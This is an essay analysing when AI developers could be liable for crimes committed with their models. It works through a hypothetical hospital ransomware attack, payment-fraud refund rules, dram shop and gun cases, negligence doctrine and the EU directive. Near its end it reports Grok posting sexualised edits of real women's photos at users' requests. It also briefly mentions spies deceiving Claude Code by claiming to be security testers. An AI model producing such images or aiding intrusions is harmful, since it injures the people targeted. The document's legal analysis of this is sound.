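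Smaller developers may have trouble too. A $2 million filter is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could close a company with only $3 million. Spier and Van Loo cite a study of American industry from 1967 to 1980, which found that greater liability risk led to about 20% more small corporations. This is evidence against liability driving small firms out, but large firms may have moved dangerous work into small companies with few assets. If AI companies did the same, a hospital could win its case against a defendant that had no money to pay.

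Compulsory insurance would help with that, since few such firms would buy enough cover voluntarily. In Shavell's earlier example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets can improve decisions about risky activities, but may also keep people with little money out of worthwhile ones. Insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, and less careful otherwise. An insurer could probably check whether a rental firm verifies its customers' identities, but judging whether a laboratory tested its model properly seems much harder.

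Another objection is that attackers will use foreign providers. Lichtman and Posner concede that one country with lax rules can shelter attackers from everywhere else, but they reply that domestic ISPs can still inspect incoming traffic. This reply is less useful for AI, because an ISP may be able to spot an attack from abroad on its way to a customer, but an American developer sees nothing of an attack carried out with someone else's model. Lichtman and Posner also suggest that countries with good rules should put pressure on the rest. That approach could apply to AI too, though it would take years.

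Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. According to studies that Spier and Van Loo cite, injured people typically receive less than half of what defendants pay, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. Getting $3 million to the hospital could therefore cost a developer more than $6 million. Insurance or a public fund may well compensate victims more cheaply, so the economic case for liability depends on whether it prevents attacks.

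### Liability when the perpetrator is out of reach

Perry and Zarsky compared how countries assign liability for anonymous defamatory comments online. In the United States, victims could sue the author but almost never the website. Israel's system was roughly the reverse. Websites could be liable, but their users were effectively immune because courts had no procedure for unmasking them. In Europe, victims could often pursue both the author and the website.

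Suing the person who wrote a defamatory comment requires paying to identify them, which may be impossible. Letting victims sue the website gives it a reason to check every comment, although very few are defamatory. Allowing both kinds of suit can create both expenses. Perry and Zarsky therefore propose "residual indirect liability". Only the writer is liable, but if the victim can't reasonably reach the writer, the website becomes liable instead.

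England's Defamation Act 2013 gives website operators a reason to know who their users are, which is cheaper than reading everything those users write. An operator generally has a defence if somebody else posted the defamatory statement. It can lose that defence if the victim lacks the information to sue the author, complains to the operator and gets no proper response. The operator can respond by supplying the author's contact details or removing the statement.

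A rental firm could use the same approach. If it verified its customers' identities and gave the hospital a name that led to the attacker, it would owe nothing. Details from a stolen card or API key shouldn't count, because they don't make the attacker any easier to reach.

Other parts of the scheme fit the hospital's case less well. Removing a defamatory comment after a complaint is useful because the comment does harm for as long as it stays online, but by the time the hospital complains, the attacker has already encrypted its records. Verifying identities may be cheaper than monitoring, but it reduces the privacy of every honest customer. Perry and Zarsky would protect the stored data and require a court to approve its disclosure.

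Perry and Zarsky also admit that a website can escape liability by naming an author who can't pay. They consider this a minor problem because the harm from an anonymous comment is often small enough for its author to cover. The problem would be serious for the hospital. If the attacker had $500,000, the developer could escape liability by naming the attacker, and the hospital would be left $2.5 million short. Perry and Zarsky suggest extending the website's liability in situations where perpetrators usually can't pay, and AI-enabled attacks on hospitals seem to fit that description.

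Spier and Van Loo also favour making the perpetrator pay first, with residual liability for the platform. In the gun model, the manufacturer covers whatever the owner can't pay. Under that version, the attacker would pay $500,000 and the developer the remaining $2.5 million, even if the developer had correctly identified the attacker. The hospital would be better off, but the developer would have less reason to spend money checking identities. Anyone drafting rules for AI misuse has to choose between these two versions or combine them.

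For publishers of open weights, residual liability could come close to strict liability. A publisher that doesn't know who downloaded its model can't name a suspect, so it would have to pay whenever the attacker escaped. It could require people to register before downloading, but one registered user could pass a copy to thousands of others.

Spier and Van Loo would make platforms liable for negligence in most cases. They would consider strict liability for exceptionally dangerous activity, such as distributing child sexual abuse material, if reasonable precautions can't prevent the harm. Strict liability makes each case simpler, because the court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care was, but it encourages more lawsuits.

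They also want courts to ask what a platform could have done to prevent the harm, rather than whether it had tried to in the past. In the 1990s, one American court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, while another had not held CompuServe liable for a newsletter it did not review. Together, the rulings gave services a reason to stop reviewing content. A developer that searches its logs for attackers will find some it missed, and if courts treat those logs as an admission of responsibility, it may stop keeping them.

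Becker's formula also applies to the third party. If hospitals could prove in only one case out of ten which developer's model an attacker had used, a developer ordered to pay for the full harm of $3 million would expect to lose $300,000 per attack. A court would have to award $30 million to make the developer take the full harm into account. Spier and Van Loo support awards larger than the harm when victims often can't tell who is responsible for their losses. A large developer could pay $30 million, but a small rental firm or a laboratory that gives its models away probably could not.

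## What happened when other industries were made liable for strangers' crimes

If the economic argument is right, making a well-placed firm pay for a crime should reduce that crime, and removing that liability might increase it. Governments have tried both. Payment fraud is the closest match to the hospital's case, because a bank rarely knows who the thief is but handles every transfer.

### Disputed cards and cash machines

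Since 1970, American law has limited a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. A 1978 law set similar limits for debit cards and cash machines, although customers who are slow to report a problem can lose more. Banks and shops bear most of the rest.

The best-known evidence on such rules is a comparison of countries by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. In the American case Judd v Citibank, a customer denied making cash withdrawals that the bank had charged to her account. The judge ruled that the bank couldn't rely on a claim that its systems were infallible, because no customer could disprove this. According to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, American banks then had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was cheating.

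In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* reports that banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

The American banks' lower spending is puzzling, since they had more to lose. British banks had bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, but Anderson thinks its real use was to show a court that they had been diligent. Most American banks protected PINs with ordinary software, and in riskier cities they put cameras at cash machines to settle disputes. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls that the economist Hal Varian later suggested an explanation, that British law made banks lazy by shielding them from the cost of their mistakes.

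British bankers predicted that automatic refunds would cause an avalanche of false claims. In the United States, such claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. The British approach harmed customers, including a police constable whose bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception after he disputed six withdrawals totalling £460.

Anderson's explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak because it gives no fraud rates for any of the countries, and Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks. British fraud was also hard to count because branches turned complaints away, and banks that don't pay for errors probably have little reason to count them. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two in three million cash-machine transactions. As the lawsuits went on, Anderson notes in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the official figure rose to one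 in 34,000, about 44 times the earlier rate.

### Britain's refund rule for deceived customers

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades the victim to send money. The bank has followed its customer's instructions, so rules on unauthorised payments don't apply. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most of these victims, with the sending firm and the receiving firm each paying half. The victim doesn't have to prove that either firm was careless, and nobody has to identify the fraudster.

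Under the rule, firms need not refund more than £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100. They can refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, for example by ignoring a specific warning, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

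Someone in Britain who lost £400 to a caller with a cloned voice could therefore get at least £300 back within days, even if the police never opened a case. The hospital would get nothing, because it is too large to qualify and its main loss isn't a payment.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that firms refunded £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money in claims that qualified. Only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims qualified. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, uses a broader measure that includes most scams outside the rule. On that measure, which is closer to what a typical victim experiences, firms refunded 65% of losses, up from 54% before the rule.

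Even that may make the scheme look better than it is, because it leaves out people who never report a scam. In PSR's *APP Fraud Survey 2025*, 39% of 506 recent victims had received nothing. About half of the victims without a refund had never asked for one, most often because they didn't realise they could. Most victims in the survey had lost less than £200, so it provides little evidence about large losses.

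### Whether the rule reduced fraud

Frontier Economics compared scams that took place in the rule's first year with those from April to December 2023, before firms began preparing for it. After adjusting for a regular summer peak, it found that monthly losses were about 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. As a share of the total value of payments, losses fell by about a third.

By contrast, Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026* (2026) summarises data from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, showing that APP losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment scams take up to 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably concern scams that happened before the rule took effect.

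To compare like with like, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) fairly objects that this count is incomplete, since victims of investment and romance scams often discover them much later. The 21% is a reasonable estimate for scams that victims discover quickly, but nobody yet knows what happened to those discovered later. Refunds have also kept growing, from £112 million in the first nine months (about £37 million a quarter), according to PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*, to £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Some growth was inevitable as older scams surfaced.

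It is harder to establish what the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no control group. Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. Among the five that had received the most scam money relative to their size, the rate fell by 52% to 94%, compared with at most 23% among the five that had received the least. Liability would produce this pattern if it put the most pressure on the worst performers. But firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to improve the next year anyway, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

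A better test uses the firms that had already been refunding their own customers under a voluntary code. For them, the main change was having to pay half the cost of scams whose proceeds arrived in their accounts. If liability caused the fall, incoming scams should have declined more than outgoing ones. According to the technical report by Frontier Economics, the rate of incoming scams, by value, fell at nine of these eleven firms, and the rate of outgoing scams fell at eight. The difference is very small, though the test is rough because one bank's checks on outgoing payments also reduce the scam payments that other banks receive.

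The interviews are more convincing. Firms outside the voluntary code had refunded only 17% of their customers' losses in 2023, so the rule exposed them to a large new cost. One said this exposure led to a review by its chief executive, new fraud-detection models and the power to hold risky payments. It called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Firms have some reason to tell a regulator's evaluator that they responded to its rule, but this account includes specific decisions. The rule probably caused part of the 21% fall, but we can't say how much.

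### Displaced scams, delayed payments and careless customers

Some fraudsters seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international APP scams on personal accounts were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million that year to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, displacement offset slightly more than half of the £73 million reduction. Losses from scams using cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and the main estimate includes most of them.

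Frontier Economics puts the extra cost to firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention. Subtracting that from £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding an assumed £18 million reduction in scams that are slow to surface, and subtracting the full £39 million of international losses, gives a range of −£4 million to £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That may be right, but on these numbers the rule roughly broke even in its first year.

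The calculation leaves out honest customers whose payments firms delayed. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a firm can hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. One firm told the evaluators it had frozen more payments than ever before. Another worried about stopping businesses from paying their staff. But firms supplied no comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate.

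In the PSR's survey, 83% of adults said they would accept slight delays in exchange for security. The question didn't mention a four-day delay, and people may answer differently when the payment is a deposit on a house.

Banks had also worried that customers would become careless once they expected a refund. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the PSR sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. However, firms told the evaluators that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. Only 23% of adults surveyed had heard of the rule, so the first year was a poor test of whether expecting a refund makes people careless.

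Total refunds stayed about the same because firms refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. The effect varied widely between firms, and at one, annual refunds rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of revenue. UK Finance complains that only banks pay, although most scams start online or by phone. According to PSR figures, 69% of APP scams by number and 30% by value started on online platforms. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) scheduled a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

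### Bars and drunk drivers

In most American states, a bar that serves someone who is obviously drunk or underage can be liable if that customer then injures somebody. Lawyers call this dram shop liability. A 2011 review by Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues for the Community Guide, a US series of reviews of public-health measures, found eleven studies of it. In those studies, liability was associated with a median reduction of 6.4% in alcohol-related road deaths, with estimates ranging from 3.7% to 11.3%.

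Most of this evidence comes from comparing states, and a state that makes bars liable may also be tightening its drink-driving laws. In Texas the change was sudden, so slow trends are unlikely to explain the drops in crashes that Wagenaar and Holder (1991) found. Single-vehicle injury crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, fell by 6.5% after a major lawsuit against a bar in 1983 and by a further 5.3% after another in 1984. The evidence that liability works is probably better for bars than for payments, since it covers more places and a longer period.

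It is less clear that liability works better than policing. The same review found only two studies of stricter enforcement against bars that serve drunk customers, with inconsistent results. Bars also have to pay for liability insurance, and some states, including Illinois, limit how much a victim can recover.

The comparison with the hospital is imperfect. Police usually know who the drunk driver was, so the bar's liability mainly helps victims when the driver can't pay. Drunk drivers also rarely mean to hurt anyone, so refusing one more drink may be enough to prevent a crash, whereas a determined attacker will look for another way to attack.

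### Websites and sex trafficking

American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In April 2018, Congress made an exception with FOSTA. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, set heavier penalties for aggravated cases, and let trafficking victims sue in more cases.

Websites reacted quickly. Craigslist closed its personal adverts in March, before the law took effect. But prosecutors made little use of their new power. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new offence by March 2021. No court had awarded a victim damages under the law's new civil provision. Prosecutors had been winning cases with older laws on racketeering and money laundering.

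Nobody has isolated the law's effect on trafficking, partly because the FBI seized Backpage, the largest site for such adverts, five days before the president signed FOSTA. The GAO found that the market then split among many sites, some of which moved abroad, and that police had more trouble gathering tips and evidence. The seizure, rather than the law, may have caused much of this. In either case, police no longer had a large American company they could subpoena.

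Sex workers reported serious side effects. In *Erased* (2020), Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online. About 72% said their finances had become less stable, and roughly a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used the closed sites to find and screen clients. The sample was small and recruited through sex workers' own networks, and the survey can't separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the Backpage seizure. Still, the harm is easy to explain, because a company can rarely tell a trafficker's advert from one posted by an adult working by choice, so a cautious company removes both.

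### The shield for gun makers

In October 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which removed most of the liability that American gun makers and dealers might have faced for crimes committed with their products. The Act has exceptions, such as for a seller who knowingly breaks a law on gun sales, and courts have disagreed about how far they extend.

The Act provides very little evidence about whether liability had been preventing harm. It applied to the whole country at once, so there are no unaffected states to compare. Many states had already passed similar protections, and victims had seldom won these cases before 2005, so Congress removed the threat of liability more than liability that courts regularly imposed. Gun homicides fell somewhat over the following decade and then rose, but too many other things affect them for either change to be evidence of the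 Act's effect.

An earlier study suggests where liability might have helped. In 2006, Webster and colleagues examined undercover police operations and lawsuits against gun dealers in three Midwestern cities. The supply of new guns to criminals fell by about 46% in Chicago and more gradually in Detroit, but didn't clearly change in Gary. The study can't separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the undercover operations. Both also targeted dealers, who, unlike manufacturers, meet the buyer and can notice when one person is obviously buying for another.

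### Four conditions, applied to AI

The cases differ in ways that partly overlap with Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability. Four of these differences seem to matter for AI.

| Case | Firm sees the individual transaction | Firm can tell bad uses from good | Users can move elsewhere | Loss is capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bank transfers | Yes | Often, with some false alarms | Partly, to international payments | Yes, at £85,000 a claim |
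| Bars | Yes | Often, from signs of drunkenness | Not easily, since nearby bars are liable too | In some states |
| Websites under FOSTA | Sees the advert, but not what follows | Rarely | Easily, to foreign sites | No |
| Gun makers | No, dealers make the sale | No | Yes, to other makers or used guns | No |
| Developer running its own service | Yes, unless the attacker splits up the work | Depends on the use | Easily, to other models | No |
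| Publisher of open weights | No | Only in general terms, before release | The attacker already has a copy | No |

Liability seems to have done some good in payments and bars, which have most of the favourable features, whereas FOSTA has almost none of them. The cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially as the features tend to occur together.

A developer running its own service can usually see more than a bank, which sees the amount and recipient of a payment. The publisher of an open-weight model is in much the same position as a gun maker. The firm that rents out the computers is, at best, the equivalent of the gun shop, where somebody might notice a suspicious buyer.

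How easily a developer can tell good uses from bad depends on the crime. Few people have a legitimate reason to make sexual images of a real person who hasn't agreed to them, so a developer can block such requests with little effect on honest users. Hacking requests are harder to judge, because an authorised security test can look just like an attack. Banks also have the advantage that their customers complain when they realise a payment was a scam, so a bank learns which payments it should have stopped and can improve its filter. A hacked hospital usually doesn't know which model the attacker used, so the developer may never hear about its mistake.

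The biggest difference between payments and AI is probably how easily offenders can switch providers. A fraudster who wants a British victim's money has to get it out of the victim's bank, while the hospital's attacker can choose among models, including foreign and downloaded ones. Even in Britain, where the rule covered almost the whole domestic market, as much as half of the benefit may have been lost because fraud moved abroad. Liability for AI companies is unlikely to do better, at least against attackers with the skill to run their own model. Less skilled offenders, such as someone making abusive images with an ordinary app, might give up.

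The £85,000 cap made the British rule easier for firms to bear and cost victims little. In the first year, only 108 qualifying claims at the firms in the evaluation exceeded the cap, and about 5% of the money in qualifying claims was above it. A scam victim can't lose more than they send, and most send modest sums. Losses from AI-enabled attacks have no such limit, since a cheap subscription could contribute to millions of dollars in damage. Lawmakers could set a cap anyway, which would make insurance easier to price and protect small developers from ruin. But a cap of $100,000 would leave $2.9 million of the hospital's loss uncovered, and one high enough to compensate the hospital might bankrupt a three-person laboratory.

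## When a developer is liable for a user's crime

British banks refund scam victims because a regulator requires it. No such rule covers the hospital, so if it sues the model's developer, its main claim will be negligence, which American judges have developed state by state. To win, the hospital would have to prove five things: that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached that duty, that the breach was a factual cause of the loss, that it was also a legal cause (close enough to the loss for the developer to be responsible), and that courts compensate this kind of loss.

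### A duty of care towards a stranger

American courts generally don't require a private person to protect others from a third person's crime. The exceptions depend largely on how predictable the crime was and how much control the defendant had.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp.* (1970), a tenant sued her landlord after an intruder attacked and robbed her in a hallway of her 585-unit building. In 1959, when she moved in, a doorman guarded the main entrance around the clock. By 1966 the landlord had let most of the building's security lapse, even though robberies and assaults there were increasing and she had asked for better protection. The court held the landlord liable because it knew about the crimes and, unlike the tenants or the police, could secure the entrances and hallways.

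The landlord cited a New Jersey decision in which the judges objected that anyone can foresee a crime almost anywhere. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the mere possibility of a crime shouldn't make anyone liable, but it considered this attack probable and predictable.

In the paid-service version of the hospital case, the developer resembles the landlord in that it knows people misuse its model and only it can close an account on its servers. But the court also relied on the relationship between landlord and tenant, which it compared to that between an innkeeper and a guest. The hospital may never have dealt with the developer, and the hospital controls the security of its own network.

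The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003) is more helpful to the hospital, because the victim there had no relationship with the defendant either. In 1999 a man paid an internet information broker for a woman's social security number, home address and workplace. A subcontractor learned where she worked by lying to her by phone. The man drove there and killed her, then himself. The court held that a broker must take reasonable care when it sells someone's personal information, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results. It added that this is especially true when the broker doesn't know the client or the client's purpose.

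If courts applied that reasoning to AI, a developer that sold advanced hacking help to an account it hadn't checked couldn't excuse itself by saying it didn't know who the customer was. The attacker's anonymity would strengthen the argument that the developer had a duty.

Still, the New Hampshire judges were answering a federal court's questions of law and did not decide whether the broker was careless or caused the death. The New Hampshire Supreme Court (2014) later listed the case among a limited set of exceptions. The broker had also sold information about one woman, whereas a model that can find software flaws could endanger almost anyone.

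In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because there were so many possible victims. The manufacturers also had little control over who used a gun, since it might pass through a distributor, a dealer and several owners before the crime. The judges left room for a claim with better evidence, for instance that particular groups of dealers supplied a disproportionate share of the guns used in crime.

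Lack of control is a better defence for the publisher of an open-weight model than for a developer that deals directly with the attacker. A court could therefore find a duty in the paid-service version of the hospital case and none in the open-weight version, though it's hard to be confident about either while courts have decided so few cases about AI.

### Careless by what standard?

The hospital would next have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. In Kline, the court said the usual practice in similar buildings could help set the standard. The trial judge had excluded most of that evidence, so the court used the landlord's own level of security in 1959. By analogy, the hospital could compare the developer's safeguards with those of its competitors, or with the developer's own earlier safeguards if it had relaxed them.

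Judging a developer against its own past safeguards is a little awkward. A landlord who had never employed a doorman would have had no earlier standard to fall below, so a developer might decide it is safer never to introduce filters. The tenant had also moved in expecting a guarded building, while the hospital never relied on the developer's filters.

The attacker's identity matters less here, because a court judges the developer by what it knew or should have found out during the attack. The developer may have ignored an automated warning, or accepted a payment card that a bank had already reported stolen. In the United States, the hospital can demand the relevant logs before trial. But a developer isn't careless merely because somebody deceived it. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 claimed to be testing their clients' defences. If a similar lie would have fooled a reasonable developer,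 the hospital's claim fails.

### What the attacker would have done otherwise

To prove factual cause, the hospital has to show that its loss probably wouldn't have happened if the developer had taken proper care. It also has to show that the attacker used the developer's model, which is very hard if the model has open weights. Even with complete logs, the hospital still has to establish what the attacker would have done if the model had refused, and it can't call an unidentified attacker to testify.

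Suppose careful developers would have refused 100 attackers who each harmed a different hospital, but 80 of them would have succeeded with another model. The chance that a more careful developer would have spared any given hospital is then only 20%. If courts applied the ordinary standard of proof strictly and had no other evidence, all 100 hospitals would lose their cases, although the developer's carelessness caused 20 of the losses. If only 40 attackers would have succeeded with another model, all 100 hospitals would win, and the developer would pay for 40 losses it could not have prevented.

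Evidence about the particular attack could change these odds. There might be evidence in a prompt log that the attacker had already tried two other models and failed, or did not know how to install one. The hospital might also show that it repaired the flaw a week later, in which case even a short delay in the attack could have saved the hospital.

### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

Even if better care would have prevented the attack, the developer's lawyers would argue that a deliberate crime is a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Courts once accepted this argument readily.

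The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, rejected it for one important group of cases in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). If the risk of a crime is what makes someone's conduct careless, the crime doesn't break the chain of causation. Leaving keys in a parked car is careless mainly because somebody may steal the car, so it would be odd to excuse the owner when somebody does. The D.C. Circuit gave that example, citing a case in which a car owner could be liable for injuries caused by a thief.

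Robert Rabin's *Enabling Torts* (1999) groups together such cases, in which the defendant carelessly gives someone else the means or opportunity to do harm. In *The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime*, Rustad and Koenig (2005) proposed applying the idea to software companies whose insecure products let criminals in. Their proposal has not become established law. It also fits the maker of the hospital's vulnerable software better than the AI developer, because the attacker exploited a flaw in the software and used a capability of the AI.

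None of this requires identifying the criminal. In Kline, the court's reasoning didn't depend on who the intruder was, and the New Hampshire court said the defendant need not have foreseen the exact event. A ransomware attack on a hospital is an easily foreseeable use of a model that can break into computers. If the attacker had used a method that no competent tester would have anticipated, the hospital would have more trouble proving foreseeability and carelessness.

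A missing attacker can matter a great deal, though, when a jury divides the blame. Suppose the jury assigns 80% of the blame for the hospital's $3 million loss to the attacker and 20% to the developer. If the state makes each wrongdoer responsible only for its own share, the hospital collects $600,000 from the developer and nothing from the attacker. If the state applies joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any wrongdoer, the developer pays $3 million and may try to recover $2.4 million from the attacker.

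States differ on this, and some let juries assign a share of responsibility to an unidentified person. In its later *Restatement* on apportionment (2000), the American Law Institute favours full recovery from a defendant whose duty was to protect the victim from the specific intentional wrong that occurred. This rule comes close to residual liability for the attacker's share, but it applies only to a developer that a court has already found careless.

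### Losses that are only money

American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage. They worry that one careless act could otherwise lead to endless claims. When an attack closes a hospital, for example, the café across the road also loses customers.

Most of the hospital's loss is cancelled operations and technicians' fees, so it would probably argue that the encryption damaged its property. The disks still work and still hold the data, but nobody can read it. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether losing access to data is physical damage. If the judge treats the loss as purely economic, the hospital could recover nothing even if it proves the rest of its case.

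A patient whose illness got worse because of a postponed operation doesn't face this obstacle, but must also prove that an earlier operation would have prevented the harm.

### Aiding and abetting

The hospital could also claim that the developer aided and abetted the attack, but it would have to prove that the developer knowingly took part, not just that it was careless.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The group had used the platforms as everyone else did, and the family did not allege that the group had used them to plan this attack. According to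 Just Security, the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

The Court suggested that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group. Claimants may argue that a model with advanced hacking skills is one of these dangerous goods. They would still have to show that the developer knew enough about the buyer.

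The US law that shields the gun industry from lawsuits makes an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico tried to use that exception, alleging that manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this wasn't enough, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and failing to supervise dealers more strictly amounted at most to indifference. The Court contrasted this with a 1943 case in which a drug company had encouraged a small-town doctor to buy far more morphine than any honest practice could need.

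Criminal law has a similar limit. In 2014, federal prosecutors charged FedEx over deliveries for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it kept making them despite repeated warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial. Some managers of Backpage, a site that ran prostitution adverts, did go to prison. Just Security notes that Backpage's staff had edited illegal adverts and coached advertisers on wording, while FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers.

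A developer that publishes reports on misuse knows that some customers are criminals, but that general awareness is not enough for liability under either Supreme Court decision. The hospital would have a much stronger claim if the developer's employees had watched this attack happen and kept the account open for the fees. It could make that claim without knowing the attacker's name, because it needs to prove that the developer knew about the attack and chose to help.

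### A product that did what the user asked

Under product liability, the hospital would argue that the model itself was defective. American courts have traditionally applied these rules to physical goods and have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by mushroom pickers who became seriously ill after relying on a reference book.

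An AI model produces text, like a book, but an agent also carries out actions, like a machine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed over a chatbot app's design, as distinct from the ideas it expressed. The hospital could try a similar argument, because its complaint is about an agent breaking into computers. Other courts may disagree, or may treat publishing a model's weights differently from selling an app.

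It is also hard to identify a defect in the model, since it did what the attacker wanted. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone can stab a person with it. But many American courts call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk without sacrificing too much usefulness. As an alternative, the hospital could propose a model that refuses to encrypt a stranger's files, or one that offers automated break-ins only to verified security testers.

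The developer would reply that the alternative also obstructs honest testers. The court would have to weigh the two, much as it would under negligence, so calling the claim strict liability helps the hospital less than it might expect. Courts also restrict product claims for purely economic loss, so the hospital would still have to persuade a judge that the encryption damaged property.

### The new European directive

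The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products fall under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was never clear. The new directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and some publishers of open weights will probably try to use that exception.

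Under the directive, only individuals and those who take over their rights, such as heirs and some insurers, can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss after the attack | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury from a delayed operation | Yes |
| A patient's medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A patient's own photographs, corrupted by the attack | Yes, if the patient didn't use them for professional purposes |
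| The hospital's encrypted records | No |
| The hospital's lost income and technicians' fees | No |
| A breach of privacy with no other damage | No |

Patients still have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage.

A third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the damage. This applies, for example, when a hacker exploits a security flaw in a product. An injured patient may therefore have a better claim against the maker of the hospital's vulnerable software than against the developer of a model that did what its user asked.

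The rules on evidence may help patients more. Once a patient has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect, though the developer can try to rebut this. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. These rules are most useful when the developer holds logs of the attack. A publisher of open weights could disclose little beyond its safety tests.

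In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's output. It would have been open to organizations as well as individuals, so the hospital might have been able to use it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

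The proposal's withdrawal probably hurt the hospital less than it seems, because even under the proposal the hospital would still have had to prove the developer's fault and connect the model's output to its loss. The hospital now depends on national law, which varies considerably. German negligence law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, while French law has no general bar on recovering them.

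### The lawsuits over Grok

The first large group of cases to raise these questions concerns sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence). Users of Musk's social network, X, could ask Grok's account there to alter somebody's photograph and post the result publicly.

Berger Montague's *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), the complaint that began a proposed class action in California, describes how this affected one woman in South Carolina. On 2 January 2026 she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed. The next day she found that Grok, at another user's request, had posted a version of the photograph showing her in a revealing bikini. More than a hundred people saw the image in the three days before X removed it, and she missed about five hours of unpaid work while dealing with it.

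According to the complaint, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were probably sexualised images of women. Not all of these would be crimes, and one user could make many. But even if each user had made 100 of them, there would be 18,000 people to trace, and the company is much easier to find than they are.

xAI is also an easier defendant than the developer in the hospital case. The image appeared under Grok's own account, so nobody has to prove which model made it. xAI both ran the model and published the result, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company harmed them itself, as well as failing to stop somebody else. If courts find no duty even in this case, the hospital will have very little chance. A victory for the plaintiffs would help the hospital less, because their images are so closely tied to xAI's own service.

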